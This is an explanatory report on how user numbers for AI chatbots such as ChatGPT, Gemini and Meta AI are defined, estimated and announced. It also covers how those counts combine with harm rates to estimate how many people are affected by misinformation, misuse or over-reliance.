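# How many people use AI chatbots, and what the numbers imply for harm

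## What counts as a user, and how a count bears on harm

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, by OpenAI's own count. Google and Meta have each announced a billion monthly users for their assistants, Gemini and Meta AI, according to Samuel Bennett's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* in The News in Data.

A chat assistant, or chatbot, is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. People use assistants to draft letters, look things up, do schoolwork and talk over their problems. With so many users, even a rare failure can affect many people, so people often estimate harm by multiplying the number of users by the share who come to some harm. How much that estimate means depends on what the company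 counted and where the rate came from.

### Registered, daily, weekly and monthly users

Most published figures are one of four counts:

- registered users: everyone who has ever opened an account, whether or not they came back;
- daily active users: those who used the service at least once on a given day;
- weekly active users: those who used it at least once in a given week;
- monthly active users: those who used it at least once in a given month.

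An invented example shows how much these counts can differ. Ten people have accounts with an assistant. Over a four-week month, two of them use it every day and two use it only on Sundays. Four others try it once each, on the Saturday of a different week. The last two signed up long ago and never open it.

| Count | Who falls within it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | all ten | 10 |
| Monthly | everyone except the two who never open it | 8 |
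| Weekly | the two daily users, the two Sunday users and one Saturday user | 5 |
| Daily, on a Wednesday | the two daily users | 2 |

All four results describe the same month of behaviour, and a company could truthfully publish any of them. The gaps are just as wide in practice. Reddit's *Q4 2025 Letter to shareholders* reports that the discussion site averaged 121.4 million daily users and 471.6 million weekly users. These figures imply that the average weekly user visited on about 1.8 days out of seven.

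Converting one count into another can introduce errors. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's figure of 200 million weekly users as "roughly 800 million a month". That would be right only if nobody used ChatGPT in more than one of the four weeks. The same calculation in the invented example gives twenty monthly users in a group of ten people. A service with 200 million weekly users could have anywhere from 200 million to 800 million users over a four-week month, and if it has regular users, the total will be well below 800 million.

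Services also define "active" differently. Reddit counts anyone who visits a page or opens the app, while OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts only people who sent a message in the previous seven days. A looser definition produces a larger count. The timing also differs, because Reddit averages its weekly figure over every day of the quarter, whereas OpenAI's published series covers only the seven days before each month begins, which could fall during exams or holidays. European Union law uses another measure, monthly users averaged over six months.

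The number of registered users is the least informative of the four counts for judging harm. ChatGPT had more than a million within five days of its release in November 2022, but that figure reflects initial curiosity and doesn't measure how many people kept using it.

### People, accounts and how much each person does

These counts don't necessarily equal the number of people. OpenAI counts email addresses and, for people who have not logged in, browser cookies (small files that websites store in a browser). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the resulting total is probably somewhat higher than the number of individuals. Shared logins can also make the count too low, since a family using one login looks like a single user. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that there is no reliable public estimate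 of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents.

Some companies do try to count people, but this takes a good deal of guesswork. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to American regulators, explains how the company estimates the number of people who use at least one of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp on a given day. Meta uses machine-learning models to find accounts that seem to belong to the same person, based on signals such as similar devices, internet addresses and user names. It then calibrates the models against surveys of its users. For WhatsApp, where encryption hides most activity, it relies mainly on phone numbers and device information. Meta puts its margin of error at about 3%, but warns that the true figure could lie outside that range. It also discloses that its measurements have sometimes exceeded outside estimates of how many people were online.

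Even a perfect count of people would measure only reach, which is how many people use a service, and not intensity, which is how much each person uses it. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Use varies a lot around that average, and adults under the age of 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

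The number of users and the amount each one uses a chatbot can also grow at different speeds. OpenAI's announced count of weekly users rose from 200 million in August 2024 to 700 million by the end of July 2025, about three and a half times as many. Over roughly the same year, the number of messages grew more than fivefold. Part of the difference comes from people sending more messages the longer they use the chatbot. OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, though that analysis left out anyone who sent no messages in their first 28 days.

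Comparisons between companies also depend on what is counted. OpenAI reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, but only four times the time spent. Time spent is probably the better guide to harms that build up with exposure, such as growing dependent on an assistant. The number of answers matters more than visits or time spent when a single bad answer can do the harm.

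### Company counts, outside estimates and surveys

A company counts users from its own records, which cover every account. No outsider can match that coverage, but the company chooses how to define a user and when to publish, and outsiders usually cannot check the count.

Outside estimates come from analytics firms, which track a sample of devices, browsers or apps and scale up what they see. A firm can apply one method to every assistant, but its sample may not resemble the world's users. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports one such estimate, from Sensor Tower, which covers users of the app over a month. OpenAI's figure from earlier in the year, more than 900 million, covered a single week and included the website, so the two numbers measure different things even though they are close. Results can also differ widely when the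 measures match. For Gemini in May 2026, Google reported 900 million monthly users, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

Of these methods, only surveys ask people directly whether they use an assistant, so they can include users who have no account. But the answers depend on memory and honesty, and Chatterji and colleagues point to reasons to expect bias when people report their own use of AI. Some people may not realise that the search box or messaging app they use contains an assistant. A survey also gives a share of some population, usually the adults of one country, so it cannot on its own confirm or refute a worldwide total.

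### Misinformation, misuse and over-reliance

"Harm" is at least as vague a word as "user". It can include misinformation, which is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. For example, an assistant gives a voter misinformation if it says the polling station closes at ten when it closes at nine.

Misuse means deliberately using an assistant to harm another person or break the law, for instance by having it write a text message that looks like it came from a neighbour's bank.

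Over-reliance means trusting or depending on an assistant more than its reliability justifies, or more than is good for the user. A man who takes all his quarrels with his wife to a chatbot, and has stopped discussing them with his friends, may be relying on it too much even if most of its advice is decent.

Misinformation, over-reliance and misuse overlap. If an assistant gives the wrong dose of a medicine, that is misinformation, and if the user takes it without reading the packet, that is over-reliance. But the three need to be measured differently. Researchers can check misinformation one answer at a time. Over-reliance develops in a person over weeks, so a single conversation will rarely reveal it. Misuse often harms people other than the user.

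### From a count to a number of people

The basic calculation is:

**people affected = users × rate of harm**

The rate of harm is the share of users who suffer a specified harm over a specified period. As a hypothetical example, if an assistant had 1 billion weekly users and 1 in 10,000 of them suffered some harm in a given week, 100,000 people would be affected that week.

Some of those people would have come to the same harm anyway. They might have found the same false claim through a search engine, or followed equally bad advice from a friend. The harm that the assistant adds is the excess harm:

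**excess harm = users × (rate with the assistant − rate without it)**

"Without it" means that people use whatever they would otherwise have used, which may be nothing. If 0.8 in 10,000 would have come to harm in that case, that accounts for 80,000 of the 100,000, and the excess is 20,000. A company or a health service can use the 100,000 to estimate how many people may need help. The excess is more relevant to whether the assistant is making things worse.

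Both formulas require the units to match. A weekly count needs a weekly rate, and a rate per message needs a count of messages. If a billion users send 26 messages each a week, a fault in 1 message in 10,000 means 2.6 million faulty messages a week. Treating that rate as a rate per user would understate the total by a factor of 26. Multiplying 100,000 people harmed a week by 52 to get 5.2 million people a year repeats the mistake about monthly users, because the same people may be harmed in more than one week. The yearly number of individuals could be anywhere from 100,000 to 5.2 million.

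Errors in the user count matter less than a tenfold error in the rate of harm. If the true count is 10% lower than the company says, the 100,000 becomes 90,000. Meta's 3% margin would shift it by only 3,000, and even a gap as wide as the one between Google's count for Gemini and Sensor Tower's would change it by about a quarter. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the 100,000 becomes a million, and if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, it becomes 10,000.

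When a harm is rare, an estimate of its rate can easily be off by a factor of ten. Suppose the harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, and researchers use an automated detector that catches every real case but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it will flag the one real case and about ten false ones, so the measured rate will be about eleven times the true one.

Estimates of excess harm are even more sensitive, because excess harm is the difference between two small numbers. If the rate without the assistant is 0.9 in 10,000 rather than 0.8, the excess falls by half, to 10,000 people. If it is 1.1, the assistant is preventing harm on balance. Nobody can directly observe the rate without the assistant. Comparing users with non-users does not settle it, since people who are already lonely or worried may be more likely to start using an assistant.

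### What the multiplication leaves out

An average rate hides differences among users. In another invented case, 900 million users have a weekly rate of 0.5 in 10,000, and a more vulnerable 100 million have a rate of 5.5 in 10,000. The total is still 100,000 people, but 55,000 of them are in the vulnerable group, which is a tenth of all users. If that group doubles, the user count rises by 10% and the number of people affected rises by 55%.

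This is hard to correct for in real samples. Chatterji and colleagues' sample of messages from all ChatGPT users left out people who gave their age as under 18, people who had not logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but a rate of harm from the same sample would not measure harm to children, and a rate of misuse would omit the banned accounts, where much of the misuse may have occurred. By OpenAI's figures, more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, so a rate that researchers measured on English conversations may not hold for them.

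The formula also assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate. A thousand advisers mostly make different mistakes at different times, but an assistant's users may all be talking to the same model, and a faulty update can reach them within days. A rate of 1 in 10,000 a week, averaged over a year, could mean that 100,000 people are harmed every week, or that no one is harmed for 51 weeks and then 5.2 million are harmed at once. The second pattern could overwhelm whatever help exists, and a study done in any of the 51 quiet weeks would find no harm.

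Some harm falls on people who don't use chatbots. If one user in a million sends fraudulent messages with an assistant's help, a billion users would include 1,000 such senders. If each of them reaches 500 targets, half a million people receive the messages, and some of those people may never have used a chatbot. The number of victims depends on how many people each offender can reach, which user counts don't measure.

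## The estimate of 100 million users in two months

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's early growth is an outside estimate by analysts at UBS, a Swiss investment bank. On 1 February 2023 they estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after its release, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. They used data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Similarweb's estimate was about 13 million unique visitors a day, counting each person once a day however often they returned. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT May Be the Fastest Growing App in History* (2023) reports that the analysts' estimates for December were about 57 million monthly users and six million a day.

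UBS shared the same note with the trade publication AI Business, whose article *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) puts the January figure at 123 million. Both figures almost certainly come from one estimate, because the article also reports growth of 116% over the previous month, and 57 million plus 116% is 123 million. So 123 million appears to be the estimate itself, and 100 million the round number that ChatGPT had passed.

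Wodecki calls the 123 million "monthly active users" in one sentence and "monthly unique visitors" in another. Similarweb estimates visitors, meaning devices that loaded the site. OpenAI now counts someone as an active user only if they send a message.

### How Similarweb estimates visitors

Similarweb describes its method only in outline, but the main steps are clear:

1. It collects browsing records from a sample of devices that run one of its consumer products. It adds data from partners such as internet providers, information from public web pages, and the internal statistics of sites that agree to share them.
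2. It cleans these records and combines them.
3. Machine-learning models scale the sample up to an estimate for everyone, using the sites with known statistics as a check.
4. For unique visitors, it treats each device as one person. It then adds the desktop and mobile totals together without removing people who appear in both, as Similarweb's *Unique Visitors* explains.

Counting devices inflates the total, because a student who used ChatGPT on a laptop and a phone counts as two visitors, but the effect is limited. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* (2023) reports Similarweb's January split for OpenAI's whole website as 65% mobile and 35% desktop. If the same split held for the 123 million, and every desktop visitor had also visited by phone, there would still have been about 80 million people. The number could be lower only if some people used several phones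 or several computers.

The scaling step could introduce a much larger error. Suppose the sample includes one in 1,000 devices worldwide, so the firm multiplies its counts by 1,000, but includes one in 500 devices owned by people who love trying new software. If 10 million of them visit a new site, the firm will see 20,000 sampled devices there and report 20 million visitors. It would undercount visitors to a site popular with people whom the sample mostly misses. Weighting by country and type of device helps with differences the firm knows about, but it can't easily look up who likes trying new software.

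ChatGPT's first users were an unusual group. Among those active in the first few months whose first names suggest a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Synthedia, citing Similarweb data, reports that only about 12% of the search traffic to OpenAI's site came from the United States. These figures don't show whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they do mean that a model tuned on established websites had less relevant data to draw on.

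*Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and colleagues, 2022) compared Similarweb's estimates for 86 websites with those of Google Analytics, a tool that site owners install to record their own traffic. Over a year, Similarweb's figures for unique visitors were 38.7% lower on average, and they were lower for 82 of the 86 sites. The two services ranked the sites in nearly the same order. Google Analytics counts browser cookies, which overstates the number of people, so part of the difference may not be Similarweb's error.

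Two details make the test less reassuring. The researchers began with 91 sites but excluded five because the two services differed by orders of magnitude, for no reason they could find. Every site in the test also shared its Google Analytics data with Similarweb, which trains its models on such data, so Similarweb's estimates may be worse for sites that don't share theirs. The company says it expects its estimates to match a site's own records in trend, but not in exact numbers. By that standard, the estimate that ChatGPT's audience roughly doubled between December and January is more reliable than the estimate that it reached 100 million.

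Estimates based on web traffic miss app use, but this hardly mattered in January 2023. OpenAI did not release a phone app until May, so nearly everyone used the website. That has since changed. ChatGPT's web traffic, as measured by Similarweb, grew about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* suggests that a shift to apps may explain the gap.

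### The New York Times figure

Two days after the UBS note, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day (reprinted in Picciano, 2023, *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*). He attributed both numbers to two people with knowledge of them. OpenAI declined to comment.

Some of the gap between 30 million and 123 million could come from definitions. Roose doesn't say what counts as a user, or over what period. If the 30 million were accounts, the number of visitors should be higher, because nobody could use ChatGPT without an account until April 2024. Similarweb would count someone who followed a link, saw a login page and left, but OpenAI wouldn't. Even people with accounts often couldn't get in because the site was at capacity.

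The figures for visits are harder to reconcile. Every visitor makes at least one visit, so 13 million visitors a day cannot make only five million visits. Similarweb's estimate, in *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February*, was 616 million visits in January, or about 20 million a day, four times the Times figure. Repeated refreshing of a busy page would not explain the gap, because Similarweb counts page loads as one visit until the user has been inactive for more than 30 minutes.

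Visitors who came once and never signed up don't explain the discrepancy either. Suppose that 93 million of the 123 million visitors did this. The remaining 30 million people would still have made 523 million visits, or about 17 million a day. To bring that down to five million visits a day, people without accounts would have had to return about as often as people with them. Both sets of figures imply about five visits per person in January but differ on the number of people, which is the pattern that a wrong scaling factor would produce.

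A single early date cannot account for both of the Times figures. The date of a count does matter, because traffic was growing quickly. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, a post by Carr on Similarweb's site, puts the growth at an average of 3.4% a day. At that rate traffic doubles in about three weeks, so a count from early January would be far below one from the end of the month. But Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT had already passed five million visits a day in its second week, around the time OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was tweeting about two million users.

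Different measures therefore explain part of the disagreement, and at least one source was probably wrong about the rest. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought the Times number much more reliable, because it came from people with inside knowledge and Similarweb's came from browser extensions. That was reasonable in February 2023, but later evidence favours Similarweb. *ChatGPT's First Birthday is November 30* (Similarweb, 2023) puts unique visitors in October 2023 at 140.7 million, shortly before OpenAI's count showed more than 100 million weekly users. A monthly total can't be smaller than a weekly one, so unless a very large share of people had moved to the new apps, Similarweb's figure was not four times too high by then.

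If it was also right about the trend between January and October, ChatGPT had at least 87 million monthly users in January. That calculation relies on the strong assumption that the error stayed the same while the site went from a novelty to one of the most visited in the world. The 123 million is plausible as a count of devices that reached the site, but the number of people who got an answer from the chatbot was probably lower, between the Times figure and 100 million.

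### The "fastest-growing" comparison

The UBS analysts wrote that "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". News reports turned this into the claim that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The evidence was a comparison with two other services, based on data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower (Taipei Times, 2023). Meta's Threads, a rival to Twitter, was added to the comparison five months later.

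| Service | Time to 100 million | Starting point | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | two months | public release, November 2022 | estimated monthly visitors to a website |
| TikTok | about nine months | global launch | monthly users |
| Instagram | two and a half years | launch in 2010 | monthly users |
| Threads | five days | launch in July 2023 | sign-ups |

The starting points are not equivalent. TikTok's nine months run from its global launch, which leaves out anything its owner had learned or built before then. Instagram began as a phone app when far fewer people had smartphones, whereas anyone with a browser could load ChatGPT's page, which is also easier than installing an app. Even so, ChatGPT's lead over Instagram does not depend on the UBS estimate. Roose noted that Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users, and by his figures ChatGPT had three times as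 many in two months. It is less certain from those figures whether ChatGPT also grew faster than TikTok, since a product with 30 million users after two months could still take nine months to reach 100 million.

Threads took the record in July 2023 by reaching 100 million sign-ups within five days, "dethroning" ChatGPT, as Reuters put it in *Meta's Twitter rival Threads surges to 100 million users faster than ChatGPT* (2023). People could join with their Instagram logins, as AARP explains, so Meta was drawing on an enormous existing audience, while OpenAI had no comparable audience.

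In a service's first month, sign-ups and monthly users are nearly equal, because almost everyone who signs up opens the app at least once, but the two numbers diverge later. Sensor Tower estimated that daily use of Threads fell from a peak of 44 million to under eight million by the end of July, according to Morris (2023), in *Threads traffic continues to spiral, now down 82%*. In October, three months after Threads passed 100 million sign-ups, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that it had "just under 100 million monthly actives", as Social Media Today reports.

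ChatGPT kept its audience better. Similarweb estimated 153 million unique visitors in February, and traffic did not fall until June. But many of the January visitors were casual users. In January the site had 13 million visitors on a typical day and 123 million over the month, so the average visitor came on about three days.

### How the estimate became a fact

The qualification began to disappear within a day. On 2 February, *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023), in Fortune, said that 100 million users "would make" ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer app, and attributed the claim to UBS. But the article's caption says that it "is the fastest-growing app in history". In July, *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* (Gordon, 2023), a story about falling traffic, used the phrase as background without citing a source.

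Other reports mistook visits for users. TechRound's *ChatGPT owner OpenAI breaks into top 50 global sites* (2023) reported the 672 million visits to OpenAI's website in January as "672 million users", more than five times the UBS estimate. Wodecki made the same mistake with ChatGPT's 266 million visits in December.

OpenAI did little to correct this. Roose reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Brockman to delete the tweet about two million users, telling him it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth. With no official figure for January, writers who needed a number could cite the UBS estimate or an anonymous leak. The UBS estimate was larger, rounder and easier to cite.

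Academic work repeated the estimate from Reuters. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) says ChatGPT "had reached" 100 million monthly users by January, without mentioning UBS or Similarweb or saying that the figure was an estimate. The paper uses the figure to show how quickly chatbots had spread through society. It then argues that AI developers pay too much attention to the risk of harm to individual users and too little to effects on society as a whole.

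*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in the United Kingdom, repeats the estimate of 100 million users and presents it as a record, two years after Threads broke that record. The study uses the figure to help explain why the British government's approach came under pressure. In a March 2023 white paper, the government put growth ahead of emerging risks but acknowledged that developments such as ChatGPT could shift that balance.

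Neither argument would change much if the true number were 30 million, because both depend only on a great many people having taken up the chatbot very quickly. The number matters more when it is multiplied by a rate of harm, because 100 million users would give more than three times as many people harmed as 30 million. Using 100 million would also apply the rate to visitors who never got past the login page and so saw no answer from ChatGPT that could have misled them.

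## OpenAI's own count of weekly ChatGPT users

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, nine months after the UBS estimate, and 1.2 billion by late September 2026. It releases the count irregularly, usually after it passes a round number. Executives announce it on stage or on social media, and it also appears in the company's sales material.

| Date | Weekly users | Where OpenAI gave the figure | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
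|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | developer conference | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | statement to reporters | about 10 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million | statement by a spokesperson | about 35 million |
| End of July 2025 | 700 million | statement by the head of ChatGPT, days later | about 55 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | developer conference | about 45 million |
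| Late February 2026 | 900 million | post by the head of ChatGPT | about 20 million |
| 31 August 2026 | more than 1 billion | post about advertising | about 16 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | developer conference | about 200 million |
| Early December 2026 | more than 1.2 billion | press briefing | little or none |

The monthly gains are rough, because most of the figures are round numbers that ChatGPT had recently passed.

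Most of these announcements were a sentence or two long and included no definition. Willison (2024) reported the 200 million figure in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* and remarked that official numbers "don't come along very often". Altman compared the 800 million with the 100 million of 2023 in a keynote speech that Willison (2025) covered in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced the 900 million in a post that CIOL quotes. OpenAI also chooses when to publish a figure, so the series contains only increases. ChatGPT could lose 50 million users every summer and regain them every autumn, and the table would not show it.

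Executives' looser remarks deserve less trust than the series. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025, after a new image generator became popular, Altman suggested in an interview with TED that the number of users had doubled in a few weeks. OpenAI had announced 400 million in February, and Dataconomy (2025) gives its figure for the end of March as 500 million. Doubling from either level would have meant at least 800 million by the spring. But on 4 August, Turley said ChatGPT was on track to reach 700 million that week (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman may have meant another measure, such as sign-ups.

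### Email addresses and browser cookies

Chatterji and colleagues, six of whom worked at OpenAI, acknowledge that a count of email addresses and browser cookies can include the same person more than once. A woman who uses ChatGPT on her phone and on an office computer in the same week, without logging in on either, counts as two users. If she clears the cookies on her phone and comes back that week, she counts as three. If she logged in everywhere with one email address, she would count once, but using a second address would make her two users again. This problem is smaller for a weekly count than for a monthly one, because people have less time to clear their cookies or change devices.

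The size of the error depends largely on how many users are logged out. OpenAI has not published that number, though Chatterji and colleagues describe logged-out users as a minority between May 2024 and mid-2025. As an invented example, if 400 million of the 1.2 billion are logged-out browsers, and each logged-out person uses two of them in a week, those browsers represent 200 million people. If one in ten of the other 800 million, which are email addresses, is somebody's second account, that removes another 80 million. The total would be 920 million people, about 23% below the announced figure. If 1 in 10,000 people were harmed each week, the estimate would fall from 120,000 people to 92,000.

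The rule also affects how fast ChatGPT seems to have grown. The 100 million users in November 2023 were all logged in, because ChatGPT still required an account. Chatterji and colleagues report almost 350 million *logged-in* users a year later and more than 700 million *total* users at the end of July 2025. Some of that apparent doubling comes from including logged-out users. Radar Digital points out that OpenAI has not made clear when it began including them in its public announcements, or whether the 2025 rule still fully applies.

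The study's growth data cover only individual plans, free or paid, and not business or education plans. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcements whether its headline figures also exclude those plans, but the difference to the total would be small. In February 2026 OpenAI reported nine million paying business users and 900 million weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so business plans would change the count by about 1%. The two counts also nearly match in the summer of 2025, when the study counted more than 700 million people on individual plans and Turley's headline figure, a few days later, was about 700 million.

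### Messages per user

Most of the growth in messages came from personal use, according to Chatterji and colleagues' daily totals.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Not related to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

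OpenAI didn't announce a user count for June 2024, but two months later it had 200 million weekly users. If it already had that many in June, the average user sent about 16 messages a week, seven or eight of them for work. A year later the average user sent 26, about seven of them for work, so practically all of the extra use per person was personal. The shift came mainly from existing users changing their habits, since the people who had joined earliest moved towards personal use almost exactly as everyone else did.

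This matters for estimates of harm based on the number of users. A harm that arises in a fixed share of personal messages would have grown eightfold while the user count grew about three and a half times. The difference can be larger for some kinds of request. Messages seeking information, such as questions about current events or products, rose from 14% of the total to 24%. Applied to the daily totals, those shares give an increase from roughly 60 million such messages a day to about 630 million, and ChatGPT could misinform someone with each answer.

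Chatterji and colleagues call the share of messages about relationships and personal reflection, 1.9%, "fairly small", but at the volume of June 2025 it comes to about 50 million messages a day. Most people asking for everyday relationship advice are presumably fine, so this figure doesn't measure harm.

The daily totals are exact, but the division between work and other uses is an estimate. The researchers used a language model to label each sampled message as probably part of someone's job or not, with up to ten earlier messages for context. They compared its labels with those of human readers on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because the sample excludes business plans, work probably makes up more than 27% of all ChatGPT use.

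The sample has other limits besides the exclusions of minors, logged-out users and banned accounts:

- It omits people who opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages. Someone with a secret to discuss may be more likely to opt out, so the sample may miss some of the most sensitive conversations.
- It removes minors only if they gave their age as under 18. Only some users state an age at all, so the sample probably contains teenagers whom the researchers could not identify.
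- The researchers first picked about 1.1 million conversations at random and then took one message from each. A conversation of 200 messages had the same chance of selection as a conversation of two, which suits a study of typical requests but gives little weight to the marathon sessions in which someone might come to depend on a chatbot.

Logged-out users also complicate the totals. The researchers had no messages from them before March 2025 and don't say whether the daily total for June 2025 includes their messages. If it does, part of the sixfold growth comes from better records. Otherwise, dividing the total by 700 million users understates how many messages logged-in users send on average.

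### Three announcements of a billion users

In the summer of 2026 news outlets reported three times that OpenAI had a billion users, and each report used a different measure.

The June figure was the Sensor Tower estimate of monthly app users that TechSpot reported, and did not come from OpenAI. By July, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) was listing it as fact without mentioning Sensor Tower.

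OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote the second announcement on 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. CTV News quotes her as writing, "Our models now reach more than one billion active users". The sentence doesn't mention ChatGPT or give the period over which users were counted. News Central TV's *OpenAI Exceeds One Billion Active Users* says the figure covers all of OpenAI's products, including the programming tool Codex. Codex would add almost nothing, since OpenAI said earlier in the year that it had just over two million weekly users. But "our models" could also include people who use other companies' products built on OpenAI's technology, and there may be many of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) rephrased the count of active users as "more than 1 billion people".

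Only the third announcement belongs in the weekly series. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had "more than 1 billion weekly active users".

The three figures are compatible, since a monthly count is never smaller than a weekly one. But a graph that plotted all three as "ChatGPT users" would appear to show growth stopping for the summer, because the measure changed each time.

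### From 1 billion to 1.2 billion

The autumn announcements are harder to reconcile. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, told the newsletter Big Technology on 2 November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that this was up from 1 billion two months earlier. But OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion on 29 September, and it was still saying "more than 1.2 billion" in early December, according to DoNews, which cites Bloomberg.

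Taken literally, these statements mean that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in September and then almost none for two months. If the figures were rounded, growth could have been steadier. For example, 1.04 billion users at the start of September, 1.16 billion at the end and 1.24 billion in early November would all round to the announced figures. But even with rounding, ChatGPT must have gained at least 100 million users in about four weeks, because a number that rounds to 1 billion is below 1.05 billion and one that rounds to 1.2 billion is at least 1.15 billion. The previous 100 million had taken about five months.

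Students returning to school and university could account for some of the increase, since young adults are heavy users. But in roughly the same season of 2025, ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, about half the pace of this increase. The products OpenAI launched on 29 September came too late to explain a figure it announced the same day.

The count would also jump if OpenAI changed what it included. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" in a sentence about developers offering their software inside ChatGPT. "Collective" may only mean that OpenAI and the developers share an audience. If it means users of all OpenAI's products, ChatGPT alone could have had fewer than 1.2 billion in September and reached that number by November, which would fit Fry's account better. But that would require tens of millions of people to use the other products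 without ever opening ChatGPT, and Codex had far fewer users than that earlier in the year.

OpenAI has published nothing that would settle the matter. Its announcements are good evidence that ChatGPT had well over a billion weekly accounts and browsers by autumn 2026, but they don't reliably show how fast it was growing from month to month.

### The missed target and the reasons to announce high numbers

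The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Figures the company had shared internally showed it was about to reach that number, seven months late. GZERO Media also reported that OpenAI, when it had 250 million users, wanted to reach a billion within a year.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so OpenAI needed another 200 million in less than three months to reach its target of 1 billion by the end of the year. It passed 900 million only in late February 2026, so it probably ended the year between 100 million and 200 million short. The Next Web attributes the slowdown partly to competition from Google's Gemini and cheaper Chinese models, and partly to the difficulty of growing quickly at that size.

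OpenAI published figures that fell short of its own goal of a billion users, which is mildly reassuring because a company willing to invent users could have announced a billion on time. Its internal figures from July also agreed with what it told advertisers at the end of August, and Radar Digital notes that nobody has produced proof of deliberate manipulation. This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's rule for counting users is sound, since a generous definition would inflate the internal and public figures equally.

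OpenAI nevertheless has strong reasons to prefer a large number, because it uses the count to sell advertising and its products. The 31 August post was a pitch to advertisers, who pay for an audience. In an earlier post, OpenAI told businesses that staff would adopt its products faster because 800 million people already knew ChatGPT. It also presented the 900 million as evidence of "product momentum". The Next Web says the number of users supports the company's valuation before its planned stock market listing.

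A company can act on these incentives without stating anything false. It can count cookies as users, announce a figure in a good week, leave out whether "active" refers to a week or a month, and say nothing when the number falls. Advertisers have particular reason to check what they are buying, because they cannot reach all 1.2 billion users. Radar Digital observes that ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, and in October they were available in 89 countries.

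### Paying users and the stock market listing

The number of paying users is harder to inflate, because few people would pay for two accounts. DoNews reports that OpenAI told reporters in early December that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying. That is about one weekly user in twelve. In February, OpenAI had 50 million individual subscribers and nine million paying business users. Even if the December figure combines the two groups, the number of paying users grew by about 70% while the weekly count grew by a third.

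OpenAI's leaders are paying less attention to the weekly count. In a memo to staff in early December, Brockman called weekly users one of several "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). He said staff should instead judge projects by their effect on revenue, because a public company would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below target. If investors now care more about revenue, OpenAI has less to gain from a flattering user count, although a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company still plans to increase the number.

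A listing would also make OpenAI more legally accountable for its figures. A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Meta's reports to regulators show how much detail a listed company may provide about its user count. OpenAI submitted a confidential filing in early July 2026, according to 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, and now expects to list in 2027.

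Outsiders cannot read a confidential filing. Even the public version need not estimate how many people use ChatGPT, because OpenAI could accurately describe only its count of email addresses and cookies. Estimates of harm would benefit more if the company also published the number of logged-out users and said when it began including them in its count.

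## Gemini and Meta AI: company counts and outside estimates

Google and Meta each announced a billion monthly users, for Gemini and Meta AI respectively, without saying what a person had to do to be counted. OpenAI, by contrast, has publicly defined a weekly ChatGPT user as someone who sent a message.

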